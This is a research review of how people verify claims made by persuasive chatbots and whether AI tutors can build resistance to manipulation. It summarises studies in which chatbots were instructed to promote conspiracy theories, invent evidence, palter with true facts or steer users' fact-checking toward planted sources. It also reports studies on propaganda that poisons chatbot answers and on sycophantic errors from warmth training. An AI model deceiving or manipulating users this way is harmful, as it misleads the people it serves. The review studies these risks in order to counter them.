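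Poor search results are the likely reason that searching can increase belief in false articles. In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded Google's first ten results. The researchers judged the sites using scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% when the article was true. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones.

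Aslett and colleagues explain this with data voids, which are searches for which few reliable pages exist. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that put "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had written about famine but had little reason to call it "engineered".

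### Whether lateral reading avoids the problem

A defender of lateral reading could reply that these people were only searching for more about the story, whereas a fact-checker would first ask who published it, then scan the results before choosing one. The fifth experiment partly supports this. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste the headline.

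Better search terms would solve only part of the problem. Headlines and addresses made up about 9% of searches, so on these figures about 26% of all searches returned an unreliable site. If nobody had pasted a headline or address, that share would have fallen only to about 21%. It's also uncertain how much of the change in belief came from the poor results, because people who get poor results may differ in other ways from those who get good ones.

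Readers who know to investigate a source also need search skills, which a brief instruction to "look it up" doesn't teach. One of Wineburg and McGrew's historians tried to find out who ran minimumwage.com, but typed its name as separate words. Every result came from the organisation she was investigating, and she soon went back to the original site. Aslett and colleagues didn't train anyone to search, so their experiments are strong evidence against giving a brief instruction alone, but not against a six-hour course.

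### When there is no page to investigate

A chatbot writes its reply for one person, so nobody else has reviewed it, and there may be no named author to look up. The user can still investigate the company or campaign that runs the chatbot. This is useful when a campaign runs it, but knowing which company makes a general assistant is little help in judging whether a particular answer is slanted.

If the reply names no sources, the user has to search for the claim itself. This is closer to what people did in Aslett and colleagues' experiments than to what the fact-checkers did. Copying a distinctive phrase from the reply into a search engine could lead to the same poor results as pasting a headline.

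Teachers have begun adapting the method. In Digital Inquiry Group's lesson *AI Chatbot Claims*, students investigate claims made by a chatbot. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson on checking AI answers. Neither is a trial, and no published trial seems to have taught lateral reading for chatbot answers and then measured whether people resisted a persuasive answer.

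Students also have to decide which answers to check. An article in Education Week (2024) criticises the advice to doubt anything that "sounds fishy", because students are still learning the subject and are less likely to notice errors. A persuasive chatbot makes errors even harder to notice by giving plausible answers.

### How long it would take to check one conversation

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers held it to human speed and length. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's UK experiment made about eight. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers took an average of 51 seconds to find the institute named as the sponsor of minimumwage.com, and 3 minutes 25 seconds to find the firm behind it. If checking each claim took as long as one of these steps, the totals would be:

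| Claims in the conversation | At 51 seconds each | At 3 minutes 25 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 12 | 10 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 37 | 31 minutes | 2 hours 6 minutes |

Checking the 37 claims would take a professional at least twice as long as the chat they came from, which lasted about 15 minutes. These estimates are rough, because finding a site's owner is a different task from checking a fact. Checking a fact can take seconds if it is a date, but might take an afternoon if it is a claim about the effects of rent control.

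Checking a few claims is more realistic. If 30% of a chatbot's claims are false, as with the most persuasive model in the 2025 experiments, five claims chosen at random have an 83% chance of including at least one false one. For the UK chatbot, whose claims were 95.7% accurate, the chance is about 20%. Spot checks can therefore expose a chatbot that often makes false claims, but they are likely to reassure people about one that misleads them with true facts.

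Against that kind of persuader, checking the conclusion makes more sense than checking the individual claims. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for a housing policy could search for the main objections to that policy and read two independent assessments of it. This would take a few minutes no matter how many claims the chatbot had made, and it's the most direct way to find out what the chatbot left out.

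### Whether people check, and whether it helps

People who have access to a search engine may not use it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web search button or any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

Checking was mostly a matter of habit, with 82 people consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less. Participants were more likely to visit websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but no more likely when its answer was wrong. They rarely followed the chatbot's references, which made up about 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened.

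People who visited more websites weren't more accurate. This result may make web searches look less useful than they are, because the researchers chose questions with conflicting or misleading information online. It is also a correlation, and people may have visited more sites when they found a question hard.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the difference was clear only when the chatbot's original answer was right. A second AI may therefore help people accept good answers but do little to help them reject bad ones.

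Some participants got answers in a warm style, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", and others got the same information in a neutral style. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer, although it didn't significantly reduce their accuracy.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, found a similar effect in an experiment with 477 people, who each put one question to what they thought was a new health assistant. It gave false answers, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the false answer more credible when the assistant was more conversational, apparently because they became less likely to think of it as a machine with a machine's limitations.

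Liao and Sundar also tested ways of prompting people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, and some of them were required to press it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of those with a choice pressed it. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who used the button.

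People who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with. Because the assistant always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether the button would also help people trust a correct answer. A manipulator could add a similar button that confirms whatever its chatbot says, so a useful check has to come from a source the manipulator doesn't control.

### Using another AI as the checker

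A separate chatbot with web access is an obvious tool for lateral reading, because it can compare many sources much faster than a person can. The American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared AI tools with ordinary search engines in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), using 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. For each story, they asked a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

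Six popular chatbots correctly debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR also compared how often each kind of tool failed to challenge a false story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those on Microsoft's Bing usually didn't.

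The comparison favored search engines, because one good link on the page was enough to avoid a failure, even though a user might click a different one. So the chatbots' better result is encouraging. But NPR and NewsGuard asked only about false stories, so a chatbot that denied everything would have got a perfect score. Google also objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

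Some chatbot answers put important warnings where few people would see them. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as though a French magazine had reported it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Citations need checking too, because separate research described by NPR found that cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

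Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when a subject is outside his expertise. He recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better. This gives the user a better list of sources, but the user still has to open them.

AI could also guide people through a check without giving them the answer. Elsweiler (2026) describes a randomised trial of a chatbot designed to do this. The trial included 261 people, and users engaged deeply with the chatbot. Relying on AI for the verdict may weaken people's own judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that people's accuracy rose during AI-assisted sessions, but they did worse without help after four weeks.

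### Planting false material where checkers will find it

When people check a claim with a chatbot, propagandists can influence the answer by publishing material for the chatbot to find. The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, 33% of the time. Seven of them cited the network's articles as sources. The network's stories fill search results and the data that web crawlers collect for AI systems, so they can affect people who never visit its sites.

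Web access may have made chatbots more likely to repeat false claims for a time. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of its tests in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. More recently, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time when asked in English and 33% when asked in Mandarin.

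The choice of chatbot matters too. Another NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. Much of that gap came from refusals to answer, which leave the claim unchecked but don't spread the falsehood.

The risk is greatest on subjects that few reliable outlets cover. An article in Lawfare warns that a handful of unreliable sources can then disproportionately influence a chatbot's answer. Aslett and colleagues found the same weakness in web searches. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot doesn't avoid a data void if both rely on the same few pages.

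Asking two chatbots has the same limitation. If each repeats a false claim 24% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will repeat it only about 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If their errors come from the same planted articles, the second chatbot could be wrong almost every time the first is, and their agreement would be weak evidence. It's better to look for an independent source than to count how many AI systems agree.

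A persuasive chatbot could also influence how people check its claims. Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality publishers encourage readers to search for distinctive phrases that lead to more of the same material. A chatbot could do this by inviting a doubtful user to look up a phrase found only in sources that support its claim. It could also offer links it has chosen, or say in advance why the user shouldn't trust a particular fact-checker. Nobody seems to have tested how well these tactics work, but users can make them harder by choosing their own search words and starting with a source the chatbot hasn't mentioned.

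## AI tutors and chatbots as trainers

People who don't stop to check a chatbot's claims can still argue back, but arguing back is hard to practise alone. McGuire's students resisted unfamiliar arguments better after writing their own refutations, but nobody told them whether those refutations were good. An AI trainer could make a misleading argument, read the person's reply, point out its weaknesses and then try a different argument. It could also write a lesson about a new rumour within minutes and deliver it cheaply to thousands of people.

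There is fairly good evidence that training people with chatbots is fast and cheap. It is much less clear that talking to a chatbot teaches people more than reading a page of text would.

### Practising against a chatbot

In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested MindFort, a website where a chatbot named Forty trains people by debating them. They analysed results from 61 of the 65 people they recruited, excluding those who failed an attention check. Each person took four lessons, one each on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene, and protecting nature.

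At the start of a lesson, people used a 15-point scale to rate how certain they were of a true statement. They rated their certainty again after some training, and a third time after reading an article that argued against the statement. The article was five paragraphs long, written in a professional style, and misused citations to support false claims. Its text was fixed, and people read it straight after the training.

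Each participant tried three kinds of training and had one lesson without training, in an order that varied from person to person. The table shows how much their certainty changed after the attack.

| Training | What people did | Average change in certainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Went straight to the attack | −2.18 |
| Reading | Read an essay supporting the true belief | −1.80 |
| Writing | Looked up evidence and refuted four misconceptions in writing | −1.62 |
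| Chatbot | Debated the misconceptions with Forty | −0.50 |

Forty first sided with a misconception, then pushed people to disprove it, mostly without giving them the answers. When someone wondered whether the harm from brushing teeth depends on the brush and how hard one brushes, Forty asked how they could investigate that. It told another person who asked for sources that finding their own would make them better at countering misinformation.

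The chatbot protected people significantly better than no training, but its advantage over reading and writing could have been due to chance. Szabó and colleagues then adjusted for how easily each person was swayed by comparing their change after each kind of training with their change after no training. On this measure, the chatbot did significantly better than both reading and writing.

That adjustment shouldn't have changed the comparison. Suppose someone's certainty falls by 2 points with no training, 1.5 points after reading and 0.5 points after the chatbot. The chatbot beats reading by 1 point. The adjustment subtracts each fall from the 2-point fall with no training, which gives a benefit of 0.5 points for reading and 1.5 for the chatbot, so the gap is still 1 point. Something else must explain why the result became significant. The researchers may have removed different outlying scores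 from each analysis.

Their other tests also give little reason to prefer the chatbot. An overall comparison of the three adjusted scores found no significant difference. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between people and between topics, none of the three kinds of training was significantly better than no training. The estimated protection was slightly higher for reading (0.45 points) than for the chatbot (0.32). So MindFort shows that a chatbot can run an inoculation lesson that people find about as enjoyable and useful as the alternatives, but not that it works better than a short essay.

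The experiment may have missed the main benefit of practice, though. Rehearsing an argument should help most against an opponent who answers back, which a fixed article can't do. Forty was also an easy opponent, because people usually disagreed with its misconceptions at once and its friendly coaching made its attacks less threatening. One participant complained that it "seemed to change its position". Szabó and colleagues suggest using two chatbots, one to attack the person's belief and one to help them defend it. The attacker would then be more like a real manipulator, which has no reason to help the learner.

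### Responding quickly to election rumours

Experts may not be able to write a lesson about each new rumour before it spreads. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* describes a way to automate most of the work. The researchers gave a language model an article promoting an election rumour and a set of official facts about election security, and prompted it to write an article refuting the rumour in advance. They revised the prompt until the model's article needed no edits, then reused the prompt for other rumours.

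In an experiment with 4,293 registered US voters, belief in a rumour rose by 0.43 points out of 10 among people who read only an article promoting it, according to *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026). Belief fell slightly among those who first read an AI-written article refuting the rumour. The researchers found no sign that such articles worked better when humans helped write them.

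Human experts still had to write a good prompt and supply reliable facts. The facts could be the harder part when a rumour is new. If officials don't know whether a voting machine failed, a model can still write a confident refutation in seconds, but nobody can yet tell whether it is correct.

### Articles compared with chatbot conversations

The same team then tested whether a conversation adds anything to an article. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, and 4,385 of them again the week after.

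Participants were randomly assigned to an article or a chatbot, with about nine in ten getting the chatbot. Some learned why certain rumours about voter fraud or voter rolls were false. The others got AI material on a neutral subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles promoting the rumours, for example that thousands of dead people were still registered in New Mexico. As with MindFort, the attack was a fixed text.

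The chatbot used the same facts as the article and followed a script. One AI model classified what the person typed, another tracked the place in the script, and a third wrote the reply. The chatbot could therefore answer questions, but it always returned to the planned lesson.

Across both formats, the lesson lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a 0–10 scale, and the effect was 0.20 points at the follow-up. It also raised confidence that votes nationwide would be counted accurately by 0.16 points. After the election, that gain had shrunk to 0.08 points and could have been chance. Republicans became much more confident after their candidate won, which made any small effect of the lesson hard to detect.

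People's belief in rumours on the topic their lesson hadn't covered also fell, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 at the follow-up. Nobody attacked them on that second topic, so this may not be umbrella protection. The lesson may instead have stopped the articles they read from making them more suspicious of elections in general.

The next table shows the effect of each format, calculated from Linegar and colleagues' simplest models.

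| Outcome (0–10 scale) | Article | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours, same day | −0.66 | −0.29 |
| Belief in the rumours, follow-up | −0.48 | −0.16 |
| Confidence in the national count, same day | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| Confidence in the national count, follow-up | −0.10 | +0.08 |

The researchers predicted that the chatbot would do better than the article. The estimates favour the article for rumours and the chatbot for confidence in the election, but no difference between the formats is statistically significant. Only 624 people got an article, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

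The chatbot may have done poorly on rumours partly because many people barely used it. About a third of those assigned to the prebunking chatbot sent fewer than three messages. If they learned nothing, the same-day effect on everyone else would be about 0.43 points (0.29 divided by 0.67), which is closer to the article's 0.66 but still below it. For a known rumour with a known answer, an article is the sensible choice because it is cheaper and there is no sign that it works less well.

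### Videos with an AI presenter

An AI can also present a lesson without holding a conversation. *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, from PERIL, an extremism research lab at American University, reports two trials from 2026 of short videos about the manipulation techniques behind antisemitic claims. The first trial, with 2,394 US adults, compared a human presenter with an AI avatar clearly labeled "AI Generated". The second covered three more antisemitic claims and had 3,698 participants.

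The first trial's video taught people to notice manufactured doubt, which means raising misleading questions about settled facts, as Holocaust deniers do. The researchers then showed them a post that used the same technique on an unrelated subject.

| When people took the test | Recognised the technique, no video | Recognised the technique, after a video |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away | 43% | 72% |
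| About two weeks later | 58% | 72% |
| About four and a half weeks later | 63% | 75% |

The gap between the groups shrank from 29 points to 12 because people who had seen no video improved by 20 points, while viewers did not get worse. That improvement probably came from practice on the repeated tests, which could also have hidden some forgetting among viewers. Less attentive people may also have dropped out.

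Viewers liked and trusted the AI presenter less, but they learned to recognise the technique just as well. PERIL gives no separate scores for the two presenters, so it is hard to judge how large a difference the trial could have missed. The effect of the roughly 20-second AI version also faded more over time than the effect of the 45-second videos.

One video in the second trial made viewers slightly more likely to believe the claim it was rebutting, that all Jews are to blame for the actions of the Israeli government. PERIL retested both the video and a version with a slightly different script, and confirmed the problem. This is a serious difficulty for lessons that an AI writes in minutes, because a lesson can look fine to its makers and still do harm. Finding out takes a trial, which uses up much of the time the AI saved.

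### Accurate with help, but no better alone

The trainers described so far prepared people in advance. Anku Rani and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied a chatbot that corrected people's judgements after they had made them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* describes a month-long study with sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the US and UK, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67.

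In each session, people judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake news. Half were AI-generated fakes. People then discussed the items with a chatbot and judged them again. The chatbot searched the web, presented what it found and tried to persuade anyone who was wrong, using a method adapted from earlier work on conspiracy theories. Finally, people judged new items on their own.

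Accuracy rose by 21.3 percentage points on the items people discussed with the chatbot, and people who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. The chatbot had an unusual advantage, because the researchers had removed the 6 items out of 55 that it got wrong.

But when people judged new items alone at the end of a session, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the fourth week than in the first session. They got worse at spotting fake items, while their accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. This looks like a loss of discernment, because if they had only become more trusting, they would have accepted more real items as well.

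The study can't show that the chatbot caused the decline, because it had no comparison group that did the same task without AI. Participants might have become bored by the third session. The study also had only 49 items to divide among the sessions, so the items in later sessions may have been harder.

Scores from the start of each session, before people used the AI, are a better guide to lasting skill. These were 6.8 points lower in the fourth week, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. So there is no sign that people learned anything lasting, and only weak evidence that they lost skill. The larger drop at the end of sessions could reflect tiredness or a short-lived habit of leaving the checking to the AI.

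An AI could argue people out of their errors without teaching them how to avoid new ones. Someone who learns that one picture is fake still needs to know what to look for or where to search to judge the next one, and in these conversations the chatbot did the searching. One participant said it had checked the stories for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

People's impressions were a poor guide to whether they had learned. The researchers classed 27% of participants as "progressive learners", who doubted the AI at first but gained confidence in it over the month. One credited the AI with teaching them to cross-check sources, but the group as a whole showed no improvement when judging items on their own.

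Asking guiding questions might work better. When the chatbot did this, people tended to be slightly less accurate about fake items during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but more accurate on new ones afterwards (0.29). Rani and colleagues examined about 20 conversation strategies, so a correlation of that size could easily occur by chance.

Stronger evidence comes from mathematics teaching. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutor-style guidance avoided this harm. Forty followed the same principle by making people find their own evidence.

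### What an unaided test should include

An unaided test measures what people can do after training, without the AI helper. MindFort, the election study and PERIL's trials all included one in a sense, because nobody had an AI to consult when they read the attack or the test post. But in MindFort and the election study, the attack repeated claims the lesson had covered, so people could resist it by remembering a few facts.

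Rani and colleagues set a harder test by asking people to judge items that nobody had discussed with them. This may explain much of the apparent conflict between their results and the election study's. Learning why one rumour is false can protect a person against that rumour for a week or more without helping them judge a picture they have never seen. PERIL's test falls between the two, since it used a new post with a familiar technique.

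*Making AI Tutoring Productive* offers a useful model for future trials. It randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to maths practice with either AI support or ordinary software support, then tested them a week later on practised and unpractised material. A trial of AI training against manipulation could likewise randomly assign people to take the same lesson with or without an AI trainer. Some weeks later, both groups would talk to a persuasive chatbot whose arguments and tactics the lesson hadn't covered. MindFort, the election study and PERIL's trials all used fixed material instead.

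### Whether people will take the training

Training works only on people who take it, and many think it is mainly for others. Johnson and Madsen (2024), in *Inoculation hesitancy*, asked 151 Americans about two- to three-minute videos that would make them more resistant to misinformation. On seven-point scales, people rated their own ability to detect misinformation at 5.5 and the average person's at 4.0. They expected to benefit from the videos (5.1) but thought others would benefit more (5.5).

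Participants rated how likely they were to watch the videos at 4.5 on average, between "neither likely nor unlikely" and "slightly likely". Actual viewing would probably be lower, because these people had already agreed to take a paid survey and only had to state an intention.

The source of the training mattered too. In a second survey, Johnson and Madsen told 210 people to imagine that the videos came from one of several organisations.

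| Who made the videos | Average likelihood of watching (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Harvard University | 4.52 |
| The Democratic Party | 3.46 |
| Meta | 3.21 |
| The Republican Party | 2.48 |
| The Russian government | 2.22 |

Harvard did no better than videos with no named source, which had scored the same in the first survey. Its average score was 4.9 among Democratic voters and 3.6 among Republican voters. Meta's low score suggests a problem for AI trainers. Most of them use models made by technology companies, and people who distrust those companies may refuse a lesson from their chatbots.

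Schools can require pupils to attend a lesson, but this doesn't guarantee they will use an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, during daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave hints and questions rather than answers.

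Nearly all students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent it messages on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17% of the exercises in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without the AI.

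Other programmes have had similar trouble. LA School Report describes one in which students were supposed to spend two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI tutor. Students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, or 3% and 8% of the planned time.

These students were learning maths, and a debate about a conspiracy theory might hold their attention better. But a trainer like Forty depends on people typing out their reasoning, which the Tennessee students seldom did. Forty, the election chatbot and Rani's chatbot all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models would probably be better at debating and giving feedback, but they may not get people to type out their arguments, and they can't give feedback without them.

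Price is less of an obstacle. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. At $15 per student, a school could afford to offer an AI trainer to everyone even if only a minority used it properly.

One way to increase use is to start the conversation for the student. Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default in January 2026, and later redesigned its site so that the tutor joins in throughout practice. Another way is to put the lesson where people already are. Social media creators shared PERIL's videos on TikTok and Instagram, where they were viewed 78,700 times for a total of 749 hours, or about 34 seconds per view. Short videos suit a feed because people can learn just by watching. A debate with a chatbot takes several minutes of effort, so it is more likely to work in a classroom or workplace, where a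 teacher or manager can set aside the time and see whether people take part.

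## Whether an AI tutor can avoid becoming a channel of influence

An AI tutor that can argue people out of false beliefs may also be able to argue them into others. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A version of GPT-4 then argued against the theory. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments, whereas corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects.

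In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the method at a time to find out why it worked. It still worked when they halved the length of the AI's replies, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, or replaced the conversation with a single message written for that person. Its effect became much weaker only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments.

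Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't noticeably weaken the effect either, but only 132 people were told, so a modest drop could have gone undetected. In the UK experiment, disclosing the AI's intent halved persuasion. Still, the lack of a noticeable drop here suggests that a tutor with good evidence doesn't need to hide its aims.

Some participants in the 2024 experiments resisted the chatbot. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes transcripts in which participants dismissed it as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows".

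### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions also allowed it to invent evidence.

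The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the gap between the two effects could easily be due to chance. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories across the experiments as false, so arguing for the truth gave the chatbot no clear advantage on average. It did seem to help produce large changes, since arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguing in favour.

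People also liked the misleading chatbot better. They rated it as more collaborative, said it gave them more new information (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14) and judged its arguments to be stronger. They thought the two chatbots were about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose in both groups, but more after the misleading conversations. (One sentence in the paper, about all four experiments combined, gives the better ratings to the chatbot that argued against the theories. It conflicts with the abstract and with the detailed results of the first two experiments.)

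One likely reason is that people had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them. A school that picked its AI tutor by asking pupils which they preferred could therefore choose badly.

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards didn't help. In the second experiment, the standard model argued for the theory as instructed in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points. The fourth experiment compared four newer models, also with their ordinary safeguards. The table shows the results when the researchers told them to promote the theory.

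| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in only 16% of conversations, but in most of the others it ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. Developers have released newer models since, so the table is a poor guide to which one a school should use today. It still shows that a capable model can resist an instruction to mislead, although most of the models tested didn't.

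The misleading conversations had much less effect on what people said they would post online. They raised the share who would publicly support the theory by no more than about 9 percentage points with any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. That is reassuring about the spread of false claims, but it could make a slanted tutor harder to catch, because a teacher who listens only to what pupils say in class might miss a change in what they believe.

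### How well correction works

After the misleading conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false information. A separate copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

The conditions for correction were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, and the correcting model had both the full transcript and the misleading chatbot's instructions. Pupils with a slanted tutor would get no correction until someone discovered the slant, perhaps a year later.

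Telling people that a chatbot tried to persuade them may also do less than rebutting its claims. When Salvi and colleagues debriefed people after the e-book experiment and let them choose again, the share choosing a promoted book fell by only about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups where the chatbot had argued for those books. Choosing a book is very different from believing a conspiracy theory, so this is only a hint. But a school that found a slant in its tutor would be wise to go through the tutor's claims with pupils instead of just sending a notice home.

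### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% in the second experiment to 5.9%, and those arguments raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

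About half of this improvement came from the model not promoting the theory. This happened in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before. The groups compared were recruited separately, and the researchers describe the third experiment as exploratory, but the difference is large.

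The remaining effect shows why accuracy isn't enough. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points under the accuracy instruction and by more than 10 in each of the earlier experiments. The researchers call this "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression, as the chatbot in the earlier example did by giving only the facts in favour of a housing policy.

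A tutor could influence pupils through its choice of examples. If every example of scapegoating comes from one party's speeches, pupils may learn to associate scapegoating with that party. The tutor could also refute the weakest objections to a policy and never mention the strongest, so that pupils think they have heard the other side.

The selection of facts can influence people even when nobody intends it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read GPT-4o's. The researchers then asked participants for their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

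| Summary | Difference from Wikipedia readers (five-point scale) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 0.10 more liberal | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 0.21 more liberal | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 0.11 more conservative | 0.13 |

The effect of the ordinary summaries was small, and it wasn't significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Wikipedia isn't a perfectly neutral standard, so the experiment can't show which text was fairer. But the ordinary summaries resemble the explanations a history tutor routinely writes, and they moved opinion about as far as summaries with a deliberate conservative slant, even though GPT-4o had no instruction to persuade anyone.

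### Warmth and trust

Companies often make AI tutors friendly to keep pupils interested. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. The models' error rates on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories then rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user sounded sad. Training two of the models to be colder caused no such increase, so warmth itself seems to be responsible.

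A discouraged pupil who believes something false is the one most likely to get a comforting wrong answer from an AI tutor, and may not see it as flattery. The Transmitter describes a 2026 study in which people put more trust in AI models that agreed with them, and often called those models "objective" or "fair".

But warmth doesn't necessarily help an AI change people's minds. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read experts' advice on a flood-protection budget for an invented city. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Some versions used praise and emojis, or explained their points with analogies from the person's job or hobbies.

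The plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only the personal analogies weakened this effect by about 7 points out of 100, while a chatbot with both reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. More than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to any of the four versions. A school therefore can't prevent steering just by choosing a tutor with a neutral tone.

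Trust in AI may matter more than tone. When Costello and colleagues combined their four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. These are only correlations, but pupils who come to trust an AI tutor because it teaches them well may also become easier for it to mislead.

### What a tutor could learn about its pupils

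Many chatbots keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes from ChatGPT histories donated by regular users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a detectable request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95%, among 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory.

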